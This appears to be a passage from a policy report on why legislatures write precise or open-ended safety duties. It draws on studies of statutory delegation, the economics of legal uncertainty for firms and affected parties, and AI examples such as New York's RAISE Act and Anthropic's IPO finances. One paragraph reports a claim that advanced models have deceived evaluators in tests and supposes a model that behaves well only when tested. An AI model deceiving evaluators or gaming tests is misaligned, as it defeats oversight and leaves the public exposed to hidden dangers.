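Four well-known laws can't show what legislatures usually do, but several statistical studies cover many more. *Legislating for Litigation* examines 217 important federal laws from 1947 to 2008 that regulate conduct within the United States. Coders divided each law into parts according to how the government or private parties would enforce them. The main analysis compares 862 of these parts with others in the same law. This removes the effects of anything that all parts of a law share, such as the year, the party in power and, usually, the subject.

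The study measures detail by counting the words that explain what conduct the law requires or forbids. Parts that neither the government nor private parties could enforce by suing averaged 788 such words. Parts that both could enforce had about 744 more, after adjustment for other differences. Congress also gave those parts more attention in committee hearings. Allowing only one of the two to sue had no clear effect.

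According to the study, legislators find courts harder to influence than agencies, so they settle more questions themselves when they expect courts to play a large role. It cites the political scientist Mark Miller's interviews with 42 members of Congress and 35 of their staff. Ninety percent said Congress has the final say in conflicts with agencies, but only 49 percent said the same about conflicts with courts.

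These results count against one version of the blame-shifting account, in which legislators deal with controversial questions by writing vague laws and leaving the courts to interpret them. Allowing both kinds of lawsuit was associated with 643 extra words when an average share of witnesses opposed that part of the law, and with 1,156 extra words when opposition was one standard deviation higher (a moderately large increase). So in the parts that relied heavily on courts, more controversy was associated with more detail. This doesn't show that controversy makes laws more detailed in general, because agencies are the main enforcers of many disputed duties.

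Extra words in a statute don't show that legislators are risk-averse. A risk-averse legislator may write more because she can't predict what judges will do, but a risk-neutral one may also write more because she expects judges to disagree with her on average.

Word counts are also a weak measure of precision. The study shows that longer passages tend to contain more definitions, exemptions and separate commands, so length partly reflects detail, but a detailed passage can still be vague. A word count would rank the Delaney clause's short ban as less precise than a long, vague list of factors for judging "unreasonable risk".

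Walters and Ash (2023), in *If We Build It, Will They Legislate?*, test whether courts can make legislators write more specific laws. They collected 1,668 state supreme court cases about whether a legislature had delegated too much power, and compared the rulings with the text of state laws up to 2012. Their best estimate is that the rulings explain about 1.5 percent of the variation in delegation.

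Even that small effect is uncertain. Walters and Ash ran 156 comparisons using different measures and periods, and about 23 (14.7 percent) were statistically significant. At their threshold, roughly 16 would be significant by chance if the rulings had no effect, though this is only a rough guide because the comparisons overlap. In a separate analysis of laws since 1950, legislatures used more words such as "may", "reasonable" and "feasible" after a court struck down a statute, the opposite of what supporters of stricter courts would want.

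Aranson and colleagues predicted that stricter courts would lead to fewer statutes. Walters and Ash's results suggest the opposite, though they measured words rather than the number of statutes. When the share of challenged laws that courts upheld rose by 27 percentage points, legislatures wrote about 10 percent fewer words.

Two of their minor findings are more useful for comparing the explanations, though both are only correlations. Legislatures with more expert staff devoted a smaller share of their laws to delegation, which fits the explanation that legislatures delegate because exact terms are hard to write, since experts make writing them easier. States with more competitive elections used more vague words, which fits the blame-shifting explanation if legislators in close races have more to fear from an unpopular choice.

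Public attention may matter more than court rulings in determining how much authority Congress gives agencies. Lavertu's (2013) conference paper, *Public Attention and Statutory Delegation of Executive-Branch Policymaking Discretion*, examines 247 important federal laws from 1947 to 1992. It measures delegation with Epstein and O'Halloran's count of the provisions that give agencies authority to make policy, and public attention with Gallup polls that asked people to name the country's most important problem. On issues that usually received little attention, 36 percent of provisions delegated authority, compared with 25 percent on issues that usually received more.

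Close votes in the House had no clear relationship with delegation once Lavertu accounted for public attention. This is weak evidence against the idea that conflict makes laws vague, because close votes are a poor measure of conflict. A bitter dispute can end in a large majority if the two sides agree on a vague compromise. This may have happened with the 2016 chemicals law, which the House passed 403 to 12.

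Lavertu's preferred explanation comes from the political scientist Terry Moe. Organised groups will want exact terms if they expect the public to keep watching, because public opinion makes future policy hard to predict. If they expect attention to fade, they may prefer to leave decisions to an agency they can lobby in relative quiet. Lavertu's example is the 2010 financial reform law. One industry lobbyist said the law settled no more than a quarter of the details, and a bankers' association had stopped lobbying Congress early to prepare to lobby the regulators.

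The bankers may therefore have accepted open terms because they expected to do better with the regulators than with Congress, not because they were indifferent to risk. If Moe is right, the same firm could want exact terms in one year and open ones in another, without any change in who owns it or how widely it spreads its risks.

Reeve Bull's recent count suggests that detailed federal statutes are fairly common. In *The Once and Future Legislature*, Bull (2025) examined the laws behind major federal regulations from 2014 and 2018 and concludes that Congress gave agencies at least reasonably detailed instructions roughly half the time. He uses the result to argue that Congress could cope if courts demanded more detail, and his publisher, the Pacific Legal Foundation, is an advocacy body that brings cases against government regulation. That purpose matters because judging whether instructions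 are "reasonably detailed" leaves room for opinion.

His sample also leaves out exact duties that apply without an agency regulation, so he may undercount precise laws. But he also counts some duties as usefully detailed that are open-ended in this report's sense, such as a law telling an agency to choose a "reasonable" limit for lead in drinking water that protects health and takes account of compliance costs. He adds that Congress almost never sets such a limit itself when doing so would take technical research, which is what the cost explanation predicts.

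### What the studies leave unmeasured

None of these studies measures how risk-averse firms or affected parties are, or how well they can spread risk, so none can test the main claim of the risk-bearing view. *Legislating for Litigation* comes closest to measuring the balance of interest groups, by counting witnesses who opposed a provision. But a diversified company and a struggling family firm would each count as one opponent.

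A better study would start by collecting data on the parties. For each firm, researchers could record how widely its shares are held, how much of its business depends on the regulated activity, and whether one strict ruling could bankrupt it. For the people affected, they could estimate the largest likely loss as a share of household wealth and check whether insurance or a public fund would cover it. Bodily injury would need a separate measure.

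Researchers would also need to know what each side asked for before the legislature settled on the wording. Letters, testimony and drafts could show this, though groups may ask for more than they expect to get. Coders should judge the precision of each element of a duty without knowing who supported it. They should also judge each element separately, because an exact fine could make a law look precise even if its safety duty was vague.

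The hardest part would be separating a preference for precision from a preference for strictness. If residents prefer a limit of 1 part per million to "reasonable care", the reason may only be that they expect reasonable care to mean 5. Researchers could ask lawyers to estimate the likely readings of each open-ended draft, or survey the parties. A survey might ask residents to choose between a certain limit of 6 and an equal chance of 1 or 9. The gamble averages 5, so residents who chose the certain 6 would be giving up some protection for certainty. The hazard's harm would have to rise in proportion to the dose, because otherwise residents might choose 6 simply to avoid the disproportionate damage at 9.

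A stronger test would use a change in who bears the risk. If some states created a public fund for property damage from chemical leaks and similar states didn't, researchers could compare what residents' groups in both asked for before and after. If the risk-bearing view is right, groups in the states with a fund should push less hard for exact terms about property damage, while their demands about cancer should change much less.

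## Whether firms are indifferent to legal uncertainty

Two duties that are equally strict on average can cost a firm very different amounts on average, so even a firm that cares only about its average costs may have good reason to oppose vague terms, or to welcome them. The risk-bearing view instead assumes that a large, widely owned firm will accept an open-ended duty as readily as a precise one if both are equally strict on average.

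### How enforcement makes vagueness costly

Scott Baker and Alex Raskolnikov show that even a risk-neutral firm may not be indifferent to legal uncertainty. In their 2017 model, on which the CLS Blue Sky Blog article is based, the firm faces targeted enforcement, so a larger violation is more likely to bring a penalty. They also consider graduated penalties, under which a larger violation brings a larger fine.

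Suppose a firm's shortfall is the gap between the precautions it takes and those the law requires. The fine is 10 times the shortfall, and the chance of enforcement is 5 percent per unit of shortfall. A firm that knows it falls short by 4 has a 20 percent chance of paying 40, which costs it 8 on average. If the duty is vague, the firm may instead fall short by 0 or by 8, with equal odds. A shortfall of 0 costs it nothing, while a shortfall of 8 brings a 40 percent chance of paying 80, or 32 on average. The firm's average cost is therefore 16, twice what it was before, even though its average shortfall is still 4.

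The cost doubles because this example combines targeted enforcement with graduated penalties. With a fixed fine of 40, both situations would cost 8. But Baker and Raskolnikov find that either feature alone can hurt a firm, because nobody rewards it for doing more than the law requires. Their example is an animal feedlot that faces stricter regulation if officials consider it a "significant" polluter. If x is the share of its waste that the feedlot captures, and a is the share that the regulator later decides was necessary, then:

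Total cost = c(x) + S × E[max(a − x, 0)]

Here c(x) is the cost of capturing the waste, S is the penalty, and E is the average over the regulator's possible decisions. The last term is the feedlot's shortfall, or zero if there is none. In the model, this shortfall is also the probability of enforcement.

Suppose the feedlot captures 50 percent of its waste. If the law clearly required 50 percent, it would face no penalty. If the regulator is equally likely to demand 20 or 80 percent, the feedlot falls 30 points short half the time, so its chance of a penalty is 15 percent. It gains nothing from exceeding the requirement by 30 points the other half of the time. It could capture slightly more or less waste in response, but it had already chosen the amount that minimised its total cost, so a small change wouldn't save much.

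A precise duty can leave some of the same uncertainty as a vague one if the facts are hard to measure. Baker and Raskolnikov compare a tax rule about "substantially all" of a company's assets with one that names a percentage. The percentage is exact, but someone still has to value the assets. New York's original $100 million threshold for AI models was also exact but hard to measure.

### When uncertainty is harmless or helpful

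A risk-neutral firm is indifferent to uncertainty about inspections or fines if that uncertainty doesn't depend on the firm's own efforts. A 20 percent chance of a fine of 40 costs the firm 8 on average. The average is still 8 if the inspection rate is equally likely to be 10 or 30 percent, or if the fine is equally likely to be 20 or 60. Baker and Raskolnikov conclude that governments that want firms to be uncertain should be vague about inspections and penalties before they are vague about the duty itself.

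If enforcement isn't targeted and penalties aren't graduated, vagueness can help or hurt a firm. Suppose any shortfall brings the same penalty, and the law requires feedlots to capture 40 percent of their waste. A feedlot that captures 50 percent is safe, while one that captures 30 percent is certain to pay. If the requirement is instead equally likely to be 10 or 70 percent, each has a 50 percent chance of paying, so vagueness hurts the more careful feedlot and helps the less careful one.

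A firm can also gain from vagueness when it needs permission before it acts and the regulator is cautious. Suppose the feedlot proposes to capture 60 percent of its waste, and its chance of approval equals the margin by which it exceeds the requirement. If the law clearly requires 50 percent, the chance is 10 percent. If the regulator is equally likely to require 20 or 80 percent, the chance is 40 percent under the first requirement and zero under the second, or 20 percent on average. The chance is already zero when the requirement is 60 percent, so a stricter one does the firm no further harm. But officials who doubt that a pesticide is safe still hurt its maker, because their doubts raise what they demand on average.

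Baker and Raskolnikov admit they can't easily prove regulators behave this cautiously, and they rely partly on private conversations with former officials. They have somewhat better evidence that firms dislike vague law. The accounting firm Grant Thornton asked 2,580 businesses in 35 jurisdictions whether they would accept higher taxes in return for clearer guidance on acceptable tax planning, and three quarters said yes.

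The survey is evidence that firms aren't indifferent to legal uncertainty, but it doesn't show why they want clarity. Governments were rewriting international tax rules at the time, so businesses faced unusual uncertainty. Respondents may also have been thinking of their own jobs or their firms' legal bills. They also gave up nothing by saying yes, as they would have by accepting a higher tax.

### When a firm can walk away

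A firm may prefer an open-ended duty to a precise one if it can drop the product when a court reads the duty strictly. Suppose a court is equally likely to read the duty loosely, in which case complying costs the firm nothing, or strictly, in which case complying costs it 40. Dropping the product costs only 25 in lost profit, so the firm would drop it after a strict reading, and its average cost is half of 25, or 12.5. If a precise duty cost 20, the firm would comply, because that is cheaper than dropping the product. The open-ended duty therefore saves it 7.5 on average.

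This helps explain why the resident and the firm in the earlier filter example might not agree on a precise duty. When the firm could not leave, both sides preferred any precise duty costing it between about 12.4 and 20 to the open-ended one. If the firm can leave for 25, it will reject any precise duty that costs more than 12.5, so both sides would accept only one costing between about 12.4 and 12.5. If leaving costs less than about 24.7, no precise duty is acceptable to both. A vague duty could then survive even if the resident took part in the negotiations and drafting cost nothing.

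If a court interprets the duty only after an accident, however, dropping the product won't remove the firm's liability for the harm. An AI developer can stop selling access to a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall every copy of a model that people have downloaded.

A judgment-proof firm has a similar reason to gamble. If it has only 25 and an even chance of owing 40, it too expects to pay 12.5, but the victims bear the 15 it can't pay. Kotowski and colleagues give the example of a bank whose risky behaviour could endanger the whole economy, causing damage the bank couldn't pay for. A firm that expects large future profits has more to lose from bankruptcy, so it may avoid the gamble even if its present assets are small.

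High initial compliance costs can also make a firm prefer a gamble. In a footnote, Aranson and colleagues suggest that such costs may give firms "concave payoffs" as regulation becomes more intrusive, and so make them risk-acceptant. The conclusion can be right, but the payoffs would have to be convex. A firm with concave payoffs is risk-averse, because it loses more from a step towards stricter regulation than it gains from an equal step towards looser regulation.

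| Strictness of the duty | Cost if the first steps are expensive | Cost if the last steps are expensive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 30 | 10 |
| 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Equal chance of 0 or 10 | 20 on average | 20 on average |

In the middle column, the firm would rather gamble at an average cost of 20 than pay 30 for a moderately strict duty. Its costs rise quickly and then level off, so they are concave, and its payoffs, the negatives of those costs, are convex. In the last column, the firm would rather pay 10 for certain than gamble. An AI developer could face either pattern. The main cost of a mild duty may be setting up a testing team, whereas a very strict duty might delay a valuable model for months.

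### When rulings move together

A firm that does care about risk can still live with vagueness if its good and bad rulings cancel out. How well this works depends on their correlation, which is 0 if one ruling tells the firm nothing about the next and 1 if they always go the same way. If n questions are equally risky and every pair has the correlation ρ, the standard deviation of their average, a common measure of spread, is:

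Standard deviation for one question × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n)

For 25 independent questions, the square root is √(1 ÷ 25), or 20 percent. With a correlation of 0.5, it is √(13 ÷ 25), or about 72 percent.

| Correlation between rulings | Spread with 1 question | Spread with 25 questions | Spread with 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 37% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 72% | 71% |

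If the correlation is 0.5, going from 25 questions to 100 barely reduces the spread. Even if the correlation is only 0.1, the spread never falls below about 32 percent, however many questions the firm faces.

Rulings on AI safety may be highly correlated because they concern the same few products. If a court decides that "appropriate" safeguards include a certain test, that decision could affect every model a developer sells in the state. Even having thousands of customers does little to spread this risk if they all use the same models.

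A developer that sells one model nationwide may have to satisfy whichever state reads a duty most strictly, in which case its costs don't average out across states. Suppose each state is independently equally likely to read the duty loosely, at a cost of 0, or strictly, at a cost of 40, and one set of safeguards satisfies them all. With one state, the average cost is 20. With two, the chance that at least one is strict is 75 percent, so the average cost is 30. With five, the chance is about 97 percent and the average cost is nearly 39.

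AEI's *A Risk-Based Theory of Regulation and Regulatory Capture* (2024), a think-tank post, argues that technology companies often seek regulation to reduce their legal risk. Its main example is privacy, where one federal law would save companies such as Meta and Google from complying with 50 state laws. Savings like these give even a risk-neutral developer a reason to want one national law. The post also cites the economists Nicholas Bloom, Steven Davis and Scott Baker (not the Scott Baker mentioned earlier), who found that policy uncertainty reduces investment and employment in policy-sensitive sectors such as defence and healthcare.

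A uniform law isn't necessarily precise, though. A company that supports a single federal duty of "reasonable care" may want fewer authorities interpreting the law, or may hope for a weaker law than the strictest state would pass. Its support wouldn't show that it wants precise terms.

### Managers and investors

Shareholders can diversify even if their company can't, but managers usually decide what the company asks of legislators, and they have much more at stake in one firm. Anabtawi (2007), in *Some Skepticism about Increasing Shareholder Power*, points out that employees have skills and knowledge that are worth most to their present employer. They can't spread this risk across firms as outside investors can, so they tend to spend too much on reducing the firm's risks and to avoid projects that increase them.

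Anabtawi imagines a drug company choosing between a project that returns a steady 5 percent a year and one with an equal chance of returning 40 percent or nothing. The risky project returns 20 percent on average, so an investor with many other shares would probably choose it. A manager who might lose her job if it failed could prefer the steady 5 percent. She might also support a precise duty that costs the company more on average than a vague one, because an unexpectedly strict ruling under the vague duty could end her career.

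Paying managers in shares gives them a stake in the company's profits, but it also ties more of their wealth to one firm. Share ownership may therefore make them care more about average profits without making them indifferent to risk. Share options can make managers more willing to take risks, because the holder gains if the price rises and can let the option lapse if it falls.

Coffee (2021) argues in *The Future of Disclosure* that investors who own a little of nearly every company should largely ignore risks that affect only one company and concentrate on systematic risk, which affects the whole market and which diversification can't remove. He reports that the three largest American fund managers held more than 20 percent of the shares in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and cast about 25 percent of the votes. Investors with so much influence may accept losses at one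 company to prevent larger losses elsewhere.

Coffee takes an example from the legal scholar Madison Condon. Suppose BlackRock, one of the three fund managers, could make Exxon and Chevron cut their carbon emissions by 40 percent, but this reduced the two companies' share prices by 20 percent. Condon calculates that BlackRock's funds would lose $6.3 billion on those shares and gain $9.7 billion on their other holdings. Coffee warns that such calculations are difficult and prone to error, but investors sometimes act on this reasoning. In 2018 a coalition of investors persuaded Royal Dutch Shell to accept emissions targets that it had previously called onerous.

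The same logic could apply to AI. Suppose a fund owns 5 percent of every listed company, and a safeguard would reduce one developer's value by $40 billion. The fund loses $2 billion. If the safeguard also cuts the chance of a $10 trillion loss to other listed companies by one percentage point, the fund gains $5 billion on average.

Wide ownership therefore supports only part of the risk-bearing view. A diversified investor may not mind how much one developer pays to comply with a vague duty. But she can't diversify away a disaster that damages the whole market, so she shares some interests with the people the law is meant to protect. She might want a strict duty even if the developer's managers want a lenient one, and a precise duty if she feared that a vague one would be read loosely.

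But she has limited power over the developer. Coffee notes that the trustees of many American pension plans must act solely in their beneficiaries' financial interests, so they would need to show that a safeguard was likely to benefit the fund as a whole. A company's voting rules can also leave outside investors with little say, as they do at Anthropic.

### Developers that depend on AI models

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offered shares to the public in November 2026. Its prospectus shows unusually clearly how a strict reading could affect a frontier developer. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Claude is the company's main source of income. The table combines results from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared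 gains since* (2026).

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $386 million | $2.98 billion | Annual |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion | Annual |
| January to June 2026 | $16.29 billion | $693 million | Interim, usually unaudited |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | $567 million | Interim, usually unaudited |

The company also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. That loss is a poor measure of its ability to pay a fine, because most of it was an accounting charge. The charge arose because notes that investors could convert into shares became more valuable as Anthropic's value rose.

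A fine under the original text of New York's RAISE Act would hardly affect a company of Anthropic's size. The maximum for a repeat violation was $30 million, or about four hours of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. Even with targeted enforcement or graduated penalties, such a company would lose little from uncertainty about these fines.

An order to delay or withdraw a model could matter much more, because Anthropic has promised to spend so much on computing. The Tech Portal puts these commitments at about $895 billion, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the share sales in November added roughly $105 billion before fees. It could survive a temporary loss of sales, but it couldn't meet all its commitments without years of further revenue or new investment. The commitments also make exit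 expensive, so Anthropic is less able than the firm in the earlier example to gamble on a loose reading of the law and leave if it loses.

Anthropic's dependence on a few large customers adds to the risk. Financial Express reports that the company's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If they left because a ruling made Claude less useful or more expensive, Anthropic would lose much more than the cost of the safeguards.

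Anthropic's owners are less diversified than its stock market listing might suggest. *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that the seven founders own about 10 percent of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price. They also control 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A founder who lost half of a $20 billion stake would still be extremely rich, so the founders may worry more about the company's future, or about losing control of the company, than about money.

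The same article reports an estimate that index funds would buy up to 30 percent of the shares on offer by the end of the year. The offering was only about 7 percent of the company, so the funds would own up to about 2 percent of it through these purchases. Market-wide investors could complain about a dangerous model but couldn't outvote the founders.

A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic elects most of the company's directors, and the law requires the company to balance profit against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Anthropic may therefore support a strict duty that would reduce its profits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust for now, but he expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left.

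OpenAI also depends heavily on its models, but it hasn't published comparable accounts. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) repeats a single-source Reuters report that OpenAI told investors its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would rise to $70 billion by the end of 2026. These numbers are unaudited, and OpenAI declined to comment. Annualised revenue is extrapolated from a short period, so it isn't what a company earned in a year.

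### Large conglomerates and small start-ups

Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta should find it easier to withstand an adverse ruling on AI safety. Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, and Microsoft earns most of its from software and cloud computing. If a court forced one of them to withdraw a chatbot, it would still have its main business, and it could probably use some of its data centres for other work.

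But their businesses are becoming less separate. A strict reading that applied to AI models in search engines and office software could also affect their main products. Alphabet is also exposed to Anthropic through Google's stake, which The Tech Portal values at more than $100 billion. A ruling that hurt both Google's models and Anthropic's would harm Alphabet's own business and its investment.

Investors who hold shares across the AI industry have a similar problem, because what a developer spends on computing is revenue for another company. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceX's AI business over terms lasting into 2029. If Anthropic's sales collapsed, its suppliers could lose money too. WGCU reports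 that AI shares fell together in the weeks before the listing, though investors were worried mainly about debt and returns rather than safety law.

Even a conglomerate may need outside money for its AI plans. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that Meta was seeking up to $95 billion from investors in October 2026. While a company is raising money, it may want to avoid legal surprises, whatever its shareholders think of risk in general.

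It is less clear whether start-ups are indifferent to legal uncertainty. A small company with one product is barely diversified, and its founders may have most of their wealth in it. It may also have too little cash to wait for a court to interpret a vague duty. But its venture capital investors usually own parts of many start-ups, and they can lose no more than they put in. They may be happy for the company to risk a loose reading of the duty, especially if it could go out of business before anyone enforced a strict one.

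Most start-ups would also fall outside New York's original thresholds. They may benefit most from precision about whom the law covers, because a start-up that knows it is exempt can ignore the rest of the statute, however vague its safety duty is. A start-up approaching the thresholds also has to care how precise the safety duty is.

Size can also give a developer influence over what a vague duty comes to mean. The few companies that train the most capable models are more like the single large firm in Kotowski and colleagues' model than its many small ones, so they might win a milder requirement by holding back on safeguards. In the other direction, Kotowski and colleagues expect regulators to become more likely to ban an activity if banks avoid it because they anticipate a ban. Similarly, a developer that adopts a costly test early may help make it a requirement for its competitors. Either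 strategy could make vague duties attractive to a large developer, even one whose managers and owners are quite risk-averse.

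## Whether affected parties want precise terms

The risk-bearing view also assumes that people exposed to a danger want exact terms. The resident in the earlier filter example did, because the court's reading determined whether the resident kept $100,000 or $20,000. But many safety duties affect how likely a disaster is rather than how much each victim loses. In those cases, even a very risk-averse person may not care how precise the duty is.

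### When a reading changes only the chance of harm

Suppose a precise duty leaves the neighbours of a chemical plant with a 2 percent chance of dying in an explosion. An open-ended duty leaves them with a 1 percent chance if a court reads it strictly and a 3 percent chance if it reads it loosely. The two readings are equally likely, so a neighbour's overall chance of dying under the open-ended duty is:

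½ × 1% + ½ × 3% = 2%

Economists usually assume that people judge a gamble by its expected utility, the average value they place on its outcomes, weighted by probability. If p is the chance of harm, then:

Expected utility = (1 − p) × u(safe) + p × u(harmed)

Someone who dreads the explosion gives u(harmed) a very low value, which lowers her expected utility equally under both duties because p is 2 percent in each case. She therefore has no reason to prefer the precise duty, however risk-averse she is. The same is true of a worker who handles a carcinogen, if her risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose.

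This weakens the risk-bearing view where the stakes are highest. A larger loss makes people want a lower chance of harm, but it doesn't make them want more certainty about that chance. For someone who might die in a disaster covered by New York's RAISE Act, the reading of "appropriate safeguards" affects the chance of death but not how bad death is.

Risk aversion matters again if the interpretation of the duty changes the size of the loss or the compensation. Suppose a family has $250,000, including a $200,000 house, and there is a 2 percent chance that an accident destroys the house. Under a precise duty, the firm pays half the damage, so the family has $150,000 after an accident. Under an open-ended duty, the firm is equally likely to owe everything or nothing, so the family has either $250,000 or $50,000. With logarithmic utility, the family values that gamble the same as having about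 $111,800 for certain. Because the accident is unlikely, they would pay only about $1,450 in advance for the precise duty.

Risk-averse people therefore have a clearer reason to want precise terms on compensation than on safeguards. The risk-bearing view seemed to predict the opposite, that they would most want precise terms on safeguards, because safeguards determine how well the law protects them.

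### When uncertainty about the chance still matters

People who can take their own precautions may care how precise a duty is, but they won't always want exact terms. Suppose an explosion would cost a resident $1 million and moving away would cost her $25,000. If a precise duty holds the risk at 2 percent, her average loss from staying is $20,000, so she stays if she considers only averages. Now suppose an open-ended duty is equally likely to leave the risk at 1 percent or 3 percent, and a court interprets it before she decides. She can stay if the risk is 1 percent, at an average loss of $10,000, and move if it is 3 percent, at a cost of $25,000. Her average cost falls to $17,500, so she is better off with the open-ended duty.

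An affected party gains nothing from a vague duty if she has to choose her own precautions before a court decides what the duty requires, and she may lose if the right precaution depends on what the firm does. For example, if the duty might require either a warning siren or a blast wall, she doesn't know whether to plan an evacuation. If the law specifically required a siren, she would know to plan one.

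Some people also dislike not knowing the probabilities. Economists call this ambiguity aversion, although it has nothing to do with ambiguous words. A resident who can't tell how likely a loose reading of the duty is might give it a weight of 70 percent to be safe. The open-ended duty then seems to leave a risk of 2.4 percent, so she would accept a precise duty that left 2.3 percent.

This may be the best defence of the risk-bearing view for AI, because courts have decided too few cases for anyone to predict well how they will interpret the law. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a seven-country survey experiment in which people who consider AI's effects on society unpredictable preferred safety to innovation more strongly than others did. This offers some indirect support, though wanting more safety isn't the same as wanting exact rules.

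Precision can also matter when one reading of a duty affects many people at once. Suppose a million people each face a separate 2 percent risk under a precise duty. About 20,000 of them will be harmed. Under an open-ended duty, the number will be about 10,000 if the duty is read strictly or 30,000 if it is read loosely. If a compensation fund has only enough money for 20,000 victims, the loose reading means that each victim receives two thirds of what she is owed. Because the reading affects how much each victim loses, ordinary risk aversion gives each person a reason to want the precise duty.

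This reasoning applies better to many separate harms, such as AI-assisted frauds, than to a single disaster that kills everyone or no one. With such a disaster, the chance that everyone dies is 2 percent under either duty.

If the risk of a single disaster returns every year, uncertainty about how a duty will be read can favour open terms. Under a precise duty that holds the risk at 2 percent a year, the chance of avoiding the disaster for 50 years is about 36 percent. Suppose an open-ended duty instead receives one lasting reading, equally likely to set the yearly risk at 1 or 3 percent. The chance is then about 61 or 22 percent, which averages 41 percent. People who care mainly about later generations might therefore prefer the open-ended duty, even though the average risk in the first year is 2 percent under both duties.

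### Why affected parties may want open terms

Affected parties may also doubt that a precise duty will stay strict, because a list of dangers covers only those its drafters thought of. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit flaws in widely used software, to a vetted group of defenders. An older law that listed only biological and chemical weapons would not have covered this danger, but a duty to prevent "unreasonable risk" might have.

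A firm can also meet a precise duty without becoming much safer. If a statute names a test, a developer can train its model to pass that test. The AI Policy Institute's summary of the case for regulation includes the claim that advanced models have deceived evaluators in controlled tests. A model that behaves well only during tests could satisfy the statute and still be dangerous.

The better-informed side may also propose exact terms. Schwartz and Scott expected an industry without an organised rival to get clear rules that suited it. Many Americans seem to suspect AI companies of seeking such rules. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults, 43 percent thought the rules AI companies had proposed were designed mainly to benefit the companies, while only 9 percent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public.

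An agency with broad authority can sometimes do more for the public than a legislature that has to agree on exact terms. Croley (2000), in *Public Interested Regulation*, argues that agencies sometimes serve large, unorganised groups despite strong opposition from organised ones, partly because of officials' beliefs and agency procedure. His cases include the EPA's limits on ozone and fine particles and the FDA's attempt to regulate tobacco.

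These cases show the value and the weakness of open terms. Congress told the EPA to set limits "requisite to protect the public health", which let the agency tighten them as the science improved. The Supreme Court largely upheld that authority in 2001. But in 2000 it had struck down the FDA's tobacco rules because it concluded that Congress had never given the agency power over tobacco.

### When nobody enforces open terms

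Open terms protect people only if someone enforces them. Suppose that, without any duty, the dangers known when a law passes create a 4 percent chance of disaster and new dangers add 2 percent. A precise duty cuts the known part to 1 percent and does nothing about the rest, which leaves 3 percent. An open-ended duty cuts the known part to 1 percent and the new part to 0.5 percent, but only if a regulator or court enforces it. If q is the chance of enforcement, the total risk under the open-ended duty, in percent, is:

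1.5q + 6(1 − q) = 6 − 4.5q

| Chance that someone enforces the open-ended duty | Risk under the open-ended duty | Risk under a precise duty that is always enforced |
|---|---|---|
| One in three | 4.5% | 3% |
| Two in three | 3% | 3% |
| Certain | 1.5% | 3% |

If regulators always enforce the precise duty, the open-ended duty is better only if its chance of being enforced is more than two in three. Regulators may neglect precise duties too, and if they enforce the precise duty only 75 percent of the time, that threshold falls to 50 percent. But outsiders can more easily see whether a company has published a required document than whether its precautions were reasonable, so regulators are probably more likely to enforce the precise duty.

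Affected parties often can't enforce a duty themselves. Suppose a lawsuit costs $1 million and would benefit 100,000 residents by $50 each. The suit is worth $5 million to them in total, but no resident would pay for it alone, and each would rather let the others pay. *Does Interest Group Theory Justify More Intrusive Judicial Review?* (Elhauge 1991) describes this problem in lobbying and argues that organised groups can influence litigation too. Scattered residents who lose in the legislature therefore can't count on doing better in court.

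Lawmakers can help affected parties by giving them the right to sue. Wansley (2015), in *Virtuous Capture*, points out that almost every major federal environmental statute since the 1970s lets citizens sue, and that lawyers will keep bringing such cases if their fees are large and predictable enough. Lawmakers can also drop plans for such help, as the European Commission did when it announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI liability directive. According to the research programme AlgoSoc, the directive would have given citizens legal rights against harmful AI.

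A weak regulator matters more for AI models than for products that need approval before they can be sold, such as pesticides, because a developer may release AI models until someone shows that its safeguards are inadequate.

### Who speaks for the public

Nearly everyone could suffer from an AI disaster, so the affected parties are a very large group and, in theory, a badly organised one. Elhauge explains that a group's size depends on how many members decide independently, not on how many people they represent. A handful of AI companies is therefore a small group, even if millions of people own their shares. Each company gains enough from lobbying to pay for it, while each member of the public gains very little.

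Wansley notes some objections to this theory. Large groups have more voters and potential donors, and studies find that ideology is a better predictor of votes in Congress than interest groups are. Scholars also disagree about whether interest groups produce precise laws or vague ones.

People not yet born can't vote, sue or donate, so someone alive now has to speak for them, and they can't complain if that person does it badly. People and groups who might speak for the wider public also have their own interests.

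| Who speaks | How their interests may differ from the public's | Terms they may prefer |
|---|---|---|
| People already harmed | They need payment for past harm, while future victims need prevention | Open terms on fault, exact terms on compensation |
| Trade unions | They answer to current members, who may care most about jobs and pay | Exact workplace duties that members can check |
| Insurers | They care only about losses they cover | Exact terms that make losses easier to predict |
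| Victims' lawyers | They earn fees only from harms that lead to lawsuits | Open terms with broad liability |
| Safety organisations | They choose which dangers to work on and need successes to show | Exact terms if they distrust the regulator, open terms if they fear new dangers |
| Donors to safety organisations | They answer to nobody who is at risk, and may own shares in AI companies | Whatever suits their theory of the danger |

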